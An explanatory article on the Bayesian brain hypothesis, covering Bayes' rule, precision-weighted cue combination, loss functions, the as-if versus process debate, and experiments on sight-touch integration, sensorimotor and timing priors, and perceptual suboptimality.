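# The Bayesian brain hypothesis: the behavioural evidence, and whether any behaviour can be fitted as Bayes-optimal

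## What does it mean to say that the brain is Bayesian?

The Bayesian brain hypothesis is the proposal that brains deal with uncertainty as probability theory prescribes. Someone judging the speed of a car in fog, for example, has noisy and often ambiguous evidence. According to the hypothesis, the brain combines that evidence with prior expectations by Bayes' rule, then picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Psychologists have built models on this idea for vision, movement, reading and reasoning. Critics object that a modeller can nearly always find some set of expectations and losses under which the observed behaviour looks optimal.

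*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) traces the idea from the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed in 1867 that perception arises from unconscious inference, to the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 treated perception as the recovery of causes from noisy signals. Engineers also contributed signal-detection theory, which they developed for radar in the middle of the twentieth century and psychologists soon applied to hearing and sight. It gave researchers a way to calculate the best performance possible with a given amount of noise. Knill and Pouget (2004) brought these ideas together in a review called *The Bayesian brain*, and its title is now the usual name for the hypothesis.

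### Bayes' rule

The rule itself is one line:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis about the world, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The result on the left, P(H | E), is the posterior. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

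A medical example from *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* shows why the rule matters. In that paper, Bowers and Davis (2012) criticise the hypothesis at length but do not dispute the arithmetic. A 30-year-old man tests positive for lung cancer on a blood test. The prior probability that such a man has the disease is 0.005. The test comes out positive for 99.5% of people with cancer (its hit rate) and for 1% of people without it (its false-alarm rate). How likely is he to have the disease?

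Imagine 200,000 such men. A thousand have cancer, and 995 of them test positive. The other 199,000 do not, and 1,990 of those test positive anyway. So 2,985 men have a positive result and 995 of them are ill, which is one in three. The formula gives the same answer:

0.005 × 0.995 / (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.33

Even after a positive result from an accurate test, the man is probably healthy, because healthy men are so much more common that their rare false positives outnumber the true positives. The same result would give a 90-year-old lifelong smoker, whose prior is one in three, a posterior of 0.98. Weak evidence shifts the probability only slightly. If 80% of people with lung cancer cough, and 20% of everyone does, a cough raises the young man's probability of lung cancer from 0.005 to 0.02.

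Bowers and Davis apply Bayes' rule to perception with the example of seeing someone on campus who looks like your friend John. If John works there, it probably is John. If he is a neighbour you have never seen on campus, you should be less sure. If he died twenty years ago, the prior is zero, and the probability that you are seeing him stays zero however strong the resemblance. The Bayesian hypothesis adds to the familiar idea that expectations influence perception by specifying how much they should influence it.

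### Combining an expectation with a noisy reading

Most perceptual judgements concern a continuous quantity, such as a distance, so both the prior and the likelihood are curves. The bell curve is convenient because its mean and standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, define it. About two thirds of the values lie within one SD of the mean.

Suppose you must judge how far a hidden object lies to the right of a mark. Over many past trials it has lain 1 cm away on average, with an SD of 0.5 cm. That is the prior. Now you get a brief glimpse, and the glimpse puts it at 2 cm. The glimpse is subject to sensory noise, meaning random variation in the internal response to the same stimulus, so it too has an SD. Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves. The product is another bell curve, and its peak lies where the pull of the prior and the pull of the reading cancel out. Each pull is proportional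 to the distance from that source divided by the source's variance (the SD squared), which leads to

estimate = (prior mean / prior variance + reading / reading variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / reading variance)

In words, the estimate is an average of the expectation and the reading, with weights proportional to 1/variance. Statisticians call 1/variance the precision.

The prior here has a variance of 0.25 and so a precision of 4. If you glimpse the object at 2 cm with an SD of 0.5 cm, the glimpse also has a precision of 4, so the two count equally and the best estimate is 1.5 cm. If you again see it at 2 cm but the glimpse is blurrier, with an SD of 1 cm, its precision drops to 1 and the best estimate becomes (4 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 5 = 1.2 cm.

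The precisions of the prior and the reading also add, so the posterior has a precision of 8 in the sharp case (an SD of about 0.35 cm) and 5 in the blurry case (about 0.45 cm). Both SDs are smaller than that of the prior or the reading alone, so even a blurry glimpse makes the estimate more precise.

Experiments often use this formula because it distinguishes a Bayesian observer from someone who always splits the difference between expectation and evidence. Someone who splits the difference will answer 1.5 cm however blurred the glimpse is. A Bayesian observer shifts toward the prior as the evidence gets worse, and by a calculable amount. For each extra centimetre in the reading, the estimate should move 0.5 cm when the glimpse is sharp and only 0.2 cm when it is blurred.

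### Loss functions

The best action depends on the value of each possible outcome as well as on the posterior. *Bayesian Inference with Probabilistic Population Codes* (Ma, Beck and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of jumping over a stream with piranhas in it. If you can jump 2 m and the stream is 1.9 m wide, you might jump. But suppose your jump is 2 ± 0.4 m and your estimate of the width is 1.9 ± 0.5 m. If those ranges are the SDs of two independent errors, you have roughly a 44% chance of landing in the water. If staying put has a value of zero, jumping is the better choice when a fall is less than about 1.3 times as bad as a dry crossing is good. That may well be true of a warm, shallow brook, but probably not of a stream with piranhas.

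A loss function specifies how bad each action would be in each state of the world. A utility function is the same thing with the sign reversed. The Bayes-optimal choice is the action with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. When the action is to name a value, the loss function determines which summary of the posterior you ought to report. For example, if the posterior for an object's length gives a 40% chance of 1 cm, a 30% chance of 2 cm and a 30% chance of 6 cm, its peak is at 1 cm, its median at 2 cm and its mean at 2.8 cm.

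| Answer given | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm (peak) | 7.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 cm (median) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 2.8 cm (mean) | 4.56 | 1.92 | 1.0 |

Squared loss penalises large errors disproportionately, so the best answer shifts toward the unlikely but distant 6 cm and settles at the mean, where the errors on the two sides balance. Under absolute loss, each extra centimetre of error adds the same penalty. Moving the answer slightly to the right therefore helps if more than half the probability lies to the right and hurts if less than half does, so the best answer is the median. All-or-nothing loss penalises small and large errors equally, so the best answer is the single most probable value.

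When the posterior is bell-shaped, its mean, median and mode are the same, which is one reason experimenters like bell curves. With other shapes, they can differ, so a researcher must know a person's loss function before calling their answer right or wrong.

### The ideal observer and the meaning of "optimal"

An ideal observer is a model that performs a task Bayes-optimally given the noise in its evidence. Researchers compute how well it would do and compare people's performance with that.

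In the Bayesian brain hypothesis, "optimal" describes only how the brain interprets noisy signals and chooses an action. The hardware that feeds this stage can, in principle, be arbitrarily bad. Bowers and Davis, who are critics of the hypothesis, nevertheless defend it against the objection that human bodies are far from optimal. People cannot outrun cheetahs, and the human eye is poorly designed, with its photoreceptors at the back of the retina, but neither fact counts against a Bayesian account. Wolpert and Ghahramani, who apply decision theory to movement, start from the fact that noise corrupts both the signals from the senses and the commands to the muscles.

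Good performance is limited evidence of optimality, because a much simpler strategy can do almost as well. In the example of the blurry glimpse, which has an SD of 1 cm, the ideal observer's typical (root-mean-square) error over many trials is about 0.45 cm. Somebody who relies entirely on the glimpse has a typical error of 1 cm. But somebody who ignores the glimpse and answers "1 cm" every time has a typical error of only 0.5 cm, close enough to the ideal to seem near-optimal on accuracy alone. This observer can be identified from the pattern of answers, which does not change with the reading.

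An observer is optimal only for a stated prior, likelihood and loss function. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) make this a central point of their reply to Bowers and Davis. *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* states that optimal behaviour "is not defined without a specification of the problem being solved". On their account, a Bayesian model's claims are about what problem people face, and optimality is a tool for deriving predictions from those claims.

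### The as-if claim and the process claim

Two people might both answer 1.2 cm after the blurry glimpse. One person's brain stores the spread of past positions, registers how unreliable the glimpse was, and computes the weighted average. The other person has learned by trial and error that, on blurry trials, 0.8 cm plus a fifth of the reading works well. This rule gives exactly the Bayesian answer for every reading, but no part of it represents a probability.

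The as-if claim is true of both people, since both behave as if they were combining a prior and a likelihood. It means that behaviour matches a Bayesian model, and it implies nothing about how the brain produces that behaviour. The process claim, that the brain itself represents priors, likelihoods and losses and combines them, is true only of the first person. According to Bowers and Davis, a process claim requires the mind to store priors as probability distributions, estimate likelihoods from incoming data, and multiply the two. It must do this for at least some of the rival hypotheses as well as for the favourite.

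Researchers usually mark this difference with Marr's levels of description. Marr (1976), *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, described four levels, but the version researchers now use has three. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why a given solution is the right one. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that produce the solution, and the implementation level covers the physical material that carries out the steps. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, illustrated the idea with a formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina that does roughly what the formula describes, and a silicon chip built to do the same. The three are alike at the most general level of description, though a retina and a chip share no parts. Marr thought the levels were partly linked, since the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware, but held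 that the computational theory depends only on the task.

The as-if claim is made at the computational level. Griffiths and colleagues compare it with aerodynamics, which explains why a wing of a certain shape keeps a bird in the air but doesn't describe the wing's bone and muscle.

Bowers and Davis sort Bayesian researchers by their attitude to the levels of explanation below the computational one. Extreme Bayesians, who are rare, think psychology should stop at the computational level; Bowers and Davis quote two who wished to put aside "endless debates about undecidable structural issues". Methodological Bayesians use the ideal observer as a benchmark and make no commitment about mechanism. Geisler and Ringach take this position in a 2009 passage that Bowers and Davis quote: people match the Bayesian prediction in a number of tasks, but "it is unknown whether humans accomplish this with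 simple heuristics" or with Bayesian mechanisms. Theoretical Bayesians hold that the mind also performs Bayesian computations, or approximates them, at the algorithmic level.

### How authors slide from one claim to the other

Although these positions are distinct, papers often move from one to another within a paragraph. In the abstract of their review, Knill and Pouget report growing evidence that human perceptual computations are "Bayes' optimal", then state that this "leads to" the hypothesis that the brain represents sensory information "in the form of probability distributions". They acknowledge that the neurophysiological data on that hypothesis is "almost non-existent". Ma and colleagues hedge less. They cite studies in which people allow for uncertainty almost optimally, and infer that "neural circuits must represent probability distributions". The example of the person with the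 learned rule shows why "must" is too strong if the only evidence is that people gave the right answers under familiar conditions.

Oaksford and Chater have also taken both sides, as Bowers and Davis noted. In a 2007 book on reasoning, they challenge anyone who thinks reasoning is just a collection of heuristics to explain how it can be so flexible. Elsewhere in the book, they suspect that the mind's probabilistic problems are "too complex to be solved directly, by probabilistic calculation", and that it gets by with methods that need little computation and are good enough.

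In their reply, Griffiths and colleagues take a firmly methodological position. They write that comparing behaviour with an optimal solution "does not imply a belief that people are actually computing those optimal solutions", and that theoretical Bayesians, as Bowers and Davis define them, "may not exist". Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, answered by citing a 2011 article, co-written by Griffiths, that describes much current work as "pushing Bayesian models down through the algorithmic and implementation levels". Pouget, who also signed the reply, had co-written both the 2004 review and the 2006 paper with its "must". A page after doubting that theoretical Bayesians exist, Griffiths and colleagues themselves call early tests of the 2006 neural theory "encouraging".

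Much of the shift between meanings comes from the word "approximate". A mind can approximate Bayesian inference by producing answers close to the Bayesian ones, as the learned rule does, or by going through steps that resemble the Bayesian ones. Griffiths and colleagues mean the first, but readers who were excited by the claim probably took it to mean the second. Bowers and Davis suspect that the methodological position would have attracted far less attention if it had been stated plainly.

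Many articles on Bayesian modelling seem to treat a model as only a useful tool in some places and as a description of a real mechanism in others. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) used three AI models to score 6,858 quotations from 210 such articles, published between 1983 and 2025, on a seven-band scale from 0 (only a useful tool) to 100 (a real mechanism). About two thirds of the quotations scored between 11 and 27, and another 18% between 73 and 89. Only three articles stayed within one band, while 125 (59.5%) spanned four or more. Articles on perception and movement averaged 39.2, and those on higher cognition averaged 30.4.

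The spread within articles is probably less dramatic than it looks. Each article had about 33 quotations, so a few stray sentences can add a band or two, and the three AI models agreed poorly on quotations in the middle of the scale. One expert supplied all the human reference codings. The difference between fields is more robust, since it remained when the researchers dropped any one of the models.

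Researchers disagree about what "Bayesian brain" should mean. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, splits the hypothesis into two parts: the brain has an internal model of how hidden states of the world generate sensations, and it inverts that model by Bayes' rule. Gershman treats both parts as describing the brain only as if it worked this way. The internal model may not exist explicitly anywhere in the brain, and the hypothesis is "purely a 'computational-level' hypothesis". Rahnev (2019), in *The Bayesian brain: What is it and do humans have it?*, considers this usage nearly contradictory, because a claim about the brain should concern what happens in the brain. Rahnev would reserve the term for the claim that the brain's internal processes are Bayesian, and thinks no direct evidence supports that claim. Rahnev's usage fits the words better,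 but Gershman's version is the one most behavioural experiments can test.

### Why each claim needs its own evidence

Gershman notes that the general hypothesis does not specify a particular prior or likelihood. It requires only that beliefs before and after the evidence be related by Bayes' rule, and it makes no predictions until someone specifies the internal model. To test the as-if claim, a researcher therefore has to establish the prior, the sensory noise and the loss function independently of the behaviour being tested, and then check whether people's answers shift as the model predicts. A researcher who chooses those three to fit answers already collected learns much less.

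A match between people and the ideal observer cannot establish a process claim, because a learned rule or some other shortcut can give the same answers as Bayesian calculation. The evidence has to distinguish between these possibilities, for instance by testing people in a condition so new that no learned rule could cover it, or by recording from neurons. Bowers and Davis add that the Bayesian theory should then do better than its rivals in a direct comparison. They judge the methodological position instead by whether the benchmark constrains theories of the mind in ways that earlier methods did not.

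The as-if claim is the easiest of these to test cleanly, because in a laboratory the experimenter can set the prior by choosing where the targets appear, control the blur, and fix the penalty for each error.

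## Do people combine sensory evidence and expectations as Bayes' rule prescribes?

In simple laboratory tasks, people often come close. When one source of information becomes less reliable, they rely on it less, as Bayes' rule requires, and sometimes by about the right amount. The experiments differ in how much the researchers specified before looking at the answers, and so in how easily the results could have contradicted the theory.

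### Judging size by sight and touch

When you hold a cup and look at it, your eyes and your hand each give you a noisy estimate of its size. If every size is equally likely beforehand, the prior has no effect, and Bayes' rule combines the two estimates by weighting each by its precision, as it does with an expectation and a sensory estimate.

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested this on four people, who judged the height of a virtual bar about 55 mm tall. Participants saw the bar as a field of dots in stereo, while two robotic devices pushed back against the thumb and index finger as a solid bar would. Two bars appeared one after the other, for a second each, and the participant said which was taller. Ernst and Banks made sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth, at four levels of noise.

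They measured each sense alone as well as both together. Their measure was the threshold, which is how much taller a second bar must be before someone calls it taller 84% of the time. A threshold is proportional to the SD of the person's estimates, so it can stand in for the SD in the Bayesian formulas:

weight on sight = touch threshold² / (sight threshold² + touch threshold²)

1 / combined threshold² = 1 / sight threshold² + 1 / touch threshold²

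The threshold for touch was about 8.5% of the bar's height. The threshold for sight rose from 4% with clean dots to 20% with the noisiest. Putting these rounded figures into the formulas gives the first and last rows below. The middle row is a hypothetical case in which the two senses are equally reliable.

| Dots | Sight alone | Touch alone | Predicted weight on sight | Predicted threshold with both |
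|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.2 mm | 4.7 mm | 0.82 | 2.0 mm |
| As unreliable as touch | 4.7 mm | 4.7 mm | 0.50 | 3.3 mm |
| Noisiest | 11 mm | 4.7 mm | 0.15 | 4.3 mm |

These predictions have no free parameters once the researchers know the single-sense thresholds. They could not fix a bad prediction by assuming noisier vision, because they had already measured how noisy it was. Choosing a different loss function would also have made little difference, because the posterior was a bell curve.

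To find out what weights people used, Ernst and Banks made the two senses disagree by 3 or 6 mm. Suppose a bar looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall. Someone who gives sight a weight of 0.82 should match it to an ordinary bar of 56.9 mm, and someone who gives sight a weight of 0.15 should match it to one of 52.9 mm. The participants' matches moved from the seen height toward the felt height as the dots got noisier. Both the matches and the thresholds with both senses were close to the predictions. None of the four participants noticed the conflicts.

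This rules out fixed weights. It also rules out weights that people learn gradually over similar trials, because the noise level changed at random from trial to trial and people had only a second to adjust. The result also makes sense of an older puzzle. When people grasp a square while looking at it through a lens that makes it look rectangular, the shape they report depends almost entirely on sight, but when they judge roughness, sight and touch count about equally. On the Bayesian account, sight dominates when it is much more precise than touch, and Ernst and Banks could make touch dominate by degrading sight.

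The thresholds help distinguish combining the senses from switching between them. A person who relied on sight on some trials and on touch on others could produce the right average matches, but would be no more precise than with the better sense alone. The data favour combination, though the difference is small over most of the range. With clean dots, the predicted threshold is 2.0 mm and the threshold for sight alone is 2.2 mm. Combining the senses lowers the threshold substantially, by up to 29%, only when the two are about equally reliable. With four participants, the evidence on weights is stronger than the evidence on precision.

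*Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch* (Helbig and Ernst, 2007) extended the test from size to shape. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) pointed out that the early demonstrations of near-optimal combination used seen and felt stimuli in the same place. Ernst and Banks expected people to start discounting one sense if the conflict between the two were large enough, but the conflicts they tested never exceeded 11%.

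Participants received no feedback on their accuracy, so they cannot have learned the weights from their errors in the laboratory, but they had spent more than twenty years looking at objects while handling them. Ernst and Banks suggested how the brain could get the weights right without calculating variances. If one group of neurons responds to seen height and another to felt height, noisier input spreads activity more widely across its group. Multiplying the two patterns of activity then gives a peak closer to that of the narrower pattern.

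### Learning to expect a hidden shift

Ernst and Banks assumed that expectations played no part. In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004), Körding and Wolpert taught ten people a new expectation and then varied how much they needed to rely on it. Participants slid a finger 20 cm toward a target without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the fingertip, but it vanished at the start of the movement and jumped sideways by a hidden amount. The jump averaged 1 cm to the right, with an SD of 0.5 cm, so the same arithmetic applies as for the hidden object and the blurry glimpse.

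Halfway to the target, the cursor appeared for a tenth of a second. It was a clear dot on half the trials. The other trials were split equally between a cloud of 25 dots with an SD of 1 cm, a cloud with an SD of 2 cm, and no cursor. Participants saw the cursor's final position only on the clear trials. Each person did 2,000 trials, and Körding and Wolpert analysed the last 1,000. Nobody reported noticing the shift.

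Suppose the shift on one trial is 2 cm. Someone who compensates only for what they see will move the finger 2 cm to the left. Their aim will vary, more so when the flash is blurred, but on average the cursor will land on the target whatever the shift, so a plot of the average miss against the true shift is a flat line.

Someone who also uses the expectation will guess that the shift is less than 2 cm, correct too little, and leave the cursor to the right of the target. When there is no shift they will correct too much and leave it to the left. When the shift is exactly 1 cm, the flash and the expectation agree and the average miss is zero. The line now slopes, and it crosses zero at 1 cm:

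average miss = slope × (true shift − 1 cm)

slope = sensory variance / (sensory variance + prior variance)

The slope equals the weight given to the expectation, so a Bayesian observer's slope increases as the flash gets blurrier. With simple compensation, the slope would be zero at every level of blur.

Körding and Wolpert also considered the possibility that people follow a learned rule, such as "correct by 0.3 cm plus two thirds of what you see". People could learn such a rule only from the clear trials, since only those showed their final error. If they applied it to the clouds, the slope would be the same for every level of blur.

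The slope rose with blur, and the lines crossed zero close to 1 cm. When there was no flash, people pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target on average, almost exactly the right correction. So people used the expectation and relied on it more when the evidence was worse. *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (Duffy, Igan and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the slopes from individual trials, and the table lists them next to Körding and Wolpert's estimates of sensory noise.

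| Flash | Slope | Noise inferred from people's errors (SD) | Noise if people averaged the dots perfectly (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dot | 0.33 | 0.36 cm | – |
| Small cloud | 0.58 | 0.67 cm | 0.41 cm |
| Wide cloud | 0.69 | 0.80 cm | 0.54 cm |
| None | 1.02 | – | – |

The last column is a rough calculation. The average of 25 independently scattered dots has an SD one fifth that of the cloud, and the calculation adds the noise from the clear condition. People relied on the expectation more than they should have if they could average dots that well, but perhaps they could not do so in a tenth of a second. The experiment doesn't show whether they could, because Körding and Wolpert inferred sensory noise from the slopes instead of measuring it separately, and any slope between 0 and 1 is optimal for some level of noise. They acknowledged that a quantitative test would need a direct measure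 of sensory uncertainty, and that their match with the theory was only qualitative. They tested the order of the slopes and where the lines cross zero. The slope of 1 without a flash is not evidence for or against the theory, since anyone who makes the same correction every time will produce it.

They also reconstructed each person's expectation from the data, and it resembled the true distribution. But the reconstruction used noise estimates that assumed the distribution's true SD of 0.5 cm, so part of the match in width came from that assumption.

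Six new participants faced a harder distribution, with two humps centred 2 cm to the left and right of the middle. A reading of 1 cm to the right more probably comes from the right hump than the left, so a Bayesian observer's best estimate is further right than the reading, whereas with a single central hump it would be closer to the centre. After 4,000 trials, participants' errors showed the predicted nonlinear pattern, and the humps that best fitted their answers were 4.8 cm apart. In this version of the task, however, Körding and Wolpert showed the final error on every trial and kept the blur constant to speed up learning, so a learned rule could also explain the results.

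### Did the averages mislead?

Duffy and colleagues argue that the apparent evidence for Bayesian learning in these data comes from averaging over trials, and the journal version, by Duffy, Hertel and colleagues (2022), reaches the same conclusion. In their example, Bob must guess a number drawn afresh each time, and he always guesses the previous number. His average guess will match the average number drawn, though he has not learned the distribution.

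In one analysis, Duffy and colleagues worked out where the cursor would have finished if the flash had shown the true shift, and related that position to where the flash appeared. The coefficients were 0.32 for the clear dot, 0.44 for the small cloud and 0.48 for the wide one. They conclude that people were more sensitive to the feedback when it was blurrier, which would contradict the Bayesian prediction.

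This looks like a misreading. Someone who relied entirely on the flash would bring the cursor to the target wherever the flash appeared, and the coefficient would be zero. A larger coefficient means the person left more of the shift uncorrected, as a Bayesian observer should when the flash is blurry. Duffy and colleagues report that other versions of the analysis support their conclusion, including one based on the finger's final position. But the slopes in the table come from their analysis of individual trials, so averaging did not create the original pattern.

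Their other argument is better. On trials without a flash, people's corrections depended on the last shift they had seen (coefficient 0.29), but not detectably on the running average of all the shifts so far. After a thousand trials, an ideal observer who knew that the distribution was fixed would barely react to one more example.

Still, the coefficient of 0.29 is far below Bob's, which would be 1. The rest of each correction was a constant of about 0.69 cm, which brings the total to roughly 1 cm after a typical trial. The running average hardly changes after hundreds of trials, so its influence is almost impossible to measure this way, and the standard error of its coefficient was 0.9. Most likely, people learned the average shift but kept updating it too readily, as they would if they suspected that the shifts might drift.

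In a 2018 replication, seven people did nearly the same task with a robotic handle. Their slopes again rose with blur, though the clear dot and the small cloud gave similar results. But they overcorrected on trials without a flash, pointing about 1.5 cm to the left instead of 1 cm.

### Reproducing a time interval

Timing experiments can vary the quality of the sensory evidence without blurring the stimulus, because the standard deviation of people's estimates of an interval grows roughly in proportion to its length (scalar variability). A Bayesian observer should therefore rely more on expectations when the interval is long.

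In a timing experiment at the University of Washington, published in 2010, six people saw two flashes and then pressed a key to reproduce the interval between them. The intervals ranged from 494 to 847 milliseconds (ms) in some sessions, 671 to 1,023 ms in others, and 847 to 1,200 ms in the rest. The 847 ms interval occurred in all three ranges, and people tended to make it too short when it was the longest in its range and too long when it was the shortest. Their answers moved toward the middle of every range, most strongly in the range with the longest intervals.

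The researchers compared three model observers, each with only two adjustable numbers, one for noise in measuring the interval and one for noise in pressing the key. The first model did not use the range of intervals, and it failed to match people's answers because its own did not move toward the middle of that range.

The second observer chose the most probable value under the posterior. When all intervals within a range are equally likely, that value is the measurement itself, unless the measurement falls outside the range. Because this observer corrects only those outlying measurements, its estimates had too little bias and too much scatter to match people's.

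The third model observer took the mean of the posterior, which is the best answer under squared loss. Near the top of the range, the posterior loses its upper part, which lowers its mean, so the answers shift inward well before the edge. This model matched both the bias and the scatter of all six people's answers. When the researchers fitted it to the short and long ranges only, it also predicted answers in the middle range. This is close to the advance prediction that Ernst and Banks made, because the model had to predict the effect of a new prior without any adjustment.

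People could have behaved like the best-fitting model observer without multiplying a prior by a likelihood. That observer amounts to a single curve that converts each measurement into an answer. People could have learned the curve directly from feedback, because a spot on the screen turned green when a response was close enough. The researchers found this possibility attractive because it requires no separate record of the prior or the noise.

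### How detailed is the expectation?

People in that experiment might have learned only the limits of the range. Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012), in *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, tested 25 people, including Acerbi, on interval distributions of different shapes. Participants clicked a mouse, saw a dot flash after a delay, and then tried to hold the button down for the same length of time. A line on the screen then showed the size and direction of their error.

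One experiment used intervals of 600, 675, 750, 825, 900 and 975 ms. They were equally common in one block, but in another the 675 ms interval came up on 7 out of 12 trials. People gave shorter answers in the second block, particularly for intervals near 675 ms, and their answers there varied less. The shortest and longest intervals were the same in both blocks, so people had learned something about how often each interval occurred.

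Acerbi and colleagues also manipulated the loss function by changing how the screen displayed errors. Some groups saw an ordinary error and others a lopsided one. In the groups with lopsided feedback, a lopsided loss function best explained the answers of 7 people out of 10. In a group with ordinary feedback, an ordinary loss function was best for 4 out of 6, and the lopsided one was best for none. Different combinations of prior, noise and loss can produce the same answers, but if changing one of them in the experiment changes the same one in the fitted model, the model probably reflects something real. The researchers also measured each person's sensory and motor noise in separate tasks. These measurements predicted the fitted noise well for the group, and predicted individuals' fitted sensory noise reasonably well.

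After settling the noise and the loss function, the researchers let the prior take any smooth shape and looked for the one that best explained each person's answers. For the simpler distributions, the recovered priors matched the true ones in mean, spread and skew, but gave too much probability to extreme values. The match was poorer when one interval made up 19 of 24 trials. The true SD was then 80.5 ms, while the SD of the recovered priors averaged 119.5 ms.

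Most people failed to learn distributions with two peaks accurately. In one block of Acerbi and colleagues' experiment, intervals of 600 and 975 ms each came up on a third of the trials, but people's responses still drifted toward the middle, where intervals were rare. Imprecise perception does not fully explain this, because the peaks were on average at least four sensory SDs apart. Körding and Wolpert's participants did seem to learn two peaks, but they did a different task and had 4,000 trials, compared with 500 to 1,500 practice trials and about 1,000 test trials for Acerbi and colleagues' participants. So people can use an expectation as Bayes' rule prescribes even when that expectation is only a smoothed version of the true distribution.

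Acerbi and colleagues could not rule out a simpler explanation, which they call table look-up. People saw their error after every trial, so they could have memorised which response went with which sensation. They point out that other timing studies found similar behaviour without feedback, and suggest testing whether learning transfers to new conditions without feedback.

### Learning two expectations at once

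Outside the laboratory, people need more than one expectation, as when a batter faces both a fast pitcher and a slow one and should expect different timings from each. Natsume, Roach and Miyazaki (2025), in *Concomitant motor responses facilitate the acquisition of multiple prior distributions*, studied this with 32 people, who watched three evenly spaced flashes and tried to press a key just as the third appeared. Some trials used a short set of intervals, averaging 706 ms, and others a long set, averaging 1,412 ms. Participants could tell which set was in use by whether the flashes appeared on one side of the screen or on both.

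A Bayesian observer who has learned both sets will shift answers toward 706 ms on short-set trials and toward 1,412 ms on long-set trials. Someone who has merged the sets will shift every answer toward 1,059 ms, midway between those values. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to the answers for each set and compared the curves at 1,059 ms, where the long-set curve should be higher if people have learned two expectations.

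For people who pressed only with their dominant hand, the curves almost coincided at first, and a small gap opened in the second half of the 640 trials. A model with one merged expectation explained their answers better in both halves. Its Akaike weight (its share of the support among the competing models) was 0.88 in the first half and 0.85 in the second. Another group also pressed a key with the other hand, but only for one of the two sets. They kept the sets apart from the first half onward, and the model with two expectations had weights of 0.69 and 0.83. An extra spoken response also helped people separate the sets. Natsume and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who always used the same keypress needed about 1,000 trials to separate two sets.

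In *Concomitant motor responses facilitate the acquisition of multiple timing priors*, Tanaka, Takaki and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with three groups of 20 people. Colour now marked the set, with green and orange sequences alternating. One group used only the dominant hand, one added the other hand for one colour, and one added a foot. The figures show how strongly each group's answers supported two separate expectations over a merged one.

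| Extra movement for one colour | Weight for two expectations, trials 1–320 | Trials 321–640 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Other hand | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Foot | 0.73 | 0.998 |

The group with no extra movement showed a small separation between the colours, but the preferred model changed from the first half to the second. In the other two groups the separation grew with practice.

The merging departs from the ideal, since everyone could tell from the colour and the strict alternation which set was coming. People with a merged expectation resemble a misspecified observer, who applies Bayes' rule correctly to a false assumption, here that all the intervals come from one source. Bayes' rule does not explain why tapping a foot should correct that assumption. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the brain stores timing expectations together with the movements that accompany them, possibly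 in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in planning movement, but they have no direct recordings to support this.

People may have learned a rule here too. Tanaka and colleagues gave no scores, but the third flash appeared on schedule on every trial, so people could see whether they had pressed too early or too late.

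## Where do perception and movement fall short of the Bayesian optimum?

Merging two timing expectations into one is one of many ways people do worse than an ideal observer. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, surveyed hundreds of such cases and found some in every class of perceptual task that allows the comparison. Their strict standard assumes that only bell-shaped sensory noise corrupts decisions, that people adopt the probabilities and payoffs the experimenter chose, and that they then pick the best response. Any departure counts as suboptimal, even if it results from bringing sensible everyday expectations into the laboratory.

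### Shortfalls in simple decisions

When a striped patch is equally likely to tilt clockwise or counterclockwise, an ideal observer judging the tilt favours neither answer. Most groups of people don't either, on average. But Rahnev and Denison reanalysed data from 17 people who each did four sessions of 480 trials, and found a significant bias toward one answer in 57 of the 68 sessions. People tended to keep the same bias from day to day, so the biases cancelled out only when averaged across the group.

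These leans may reduce accuracy very little. With 480 trials, a lean is statistically significant once someone gives the same answer about 55% of the time. For a person who would otherwise be right on 84% of trials, a lean of that size lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point.

People do worse when one answer is more common or pays more than the other. If clockwise patches are three times as common, or a correct "clockwise" pays three times as much, an ideal observer says "counterclockwise" only when the evidence favours it by more than three to one. Most studies find that people shift in the right direction but not far enough, and that they usually adjust less to payoffs than to frequencies. Maddox and Bohil proposed in 1998 that people adjust less to payoffs because they want to be accurate as well as to earn the most. These goals favour the same answer when the frequencies differ,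 but when the payoffs differ, earning the most sometimes means giving an answer that is probably wrong.

People also misjudge how long to spend on a decision. When they have a fixed time to earn points, most take too long over each answer, which makes them slightly more accurate but loses them many trials. They stop too soon when searching for rare targets, and even trained doctors and airport screeners miss too many. Wolfe and colleagues got people to search for longer by first giving them a block with many targets and feedback, so the misses don't simply reflect a limit on what people can see.

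People are also overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Maniscalco and Lau estimated in 2012 that people's confidence ratings reflected only 77% of the information available for the decision itself, though some later studies found almost no loss.

Rahnev and Denison sort the proposed causes by the part of the Bayesian calculation that they affect. The table gives examples.

| Part | What might go wrong | A finding this could explain |
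|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | People can't fully process every stimulus, or the experimenter has misjudged the noise | Seeing both alternatives raises sensitivity by less than the predicted factor of √2 |
| Prior | People keep expectations that suit everyday life | Answers drift toward the answer on the previous trial |
| Cost function | People care about accuracy or speed as well as the reward | Payoffs shift answers too little |
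| Decision rule | People use a simpler rule or ignore some evidence | People apply one standard to both faint and clear stimuli |

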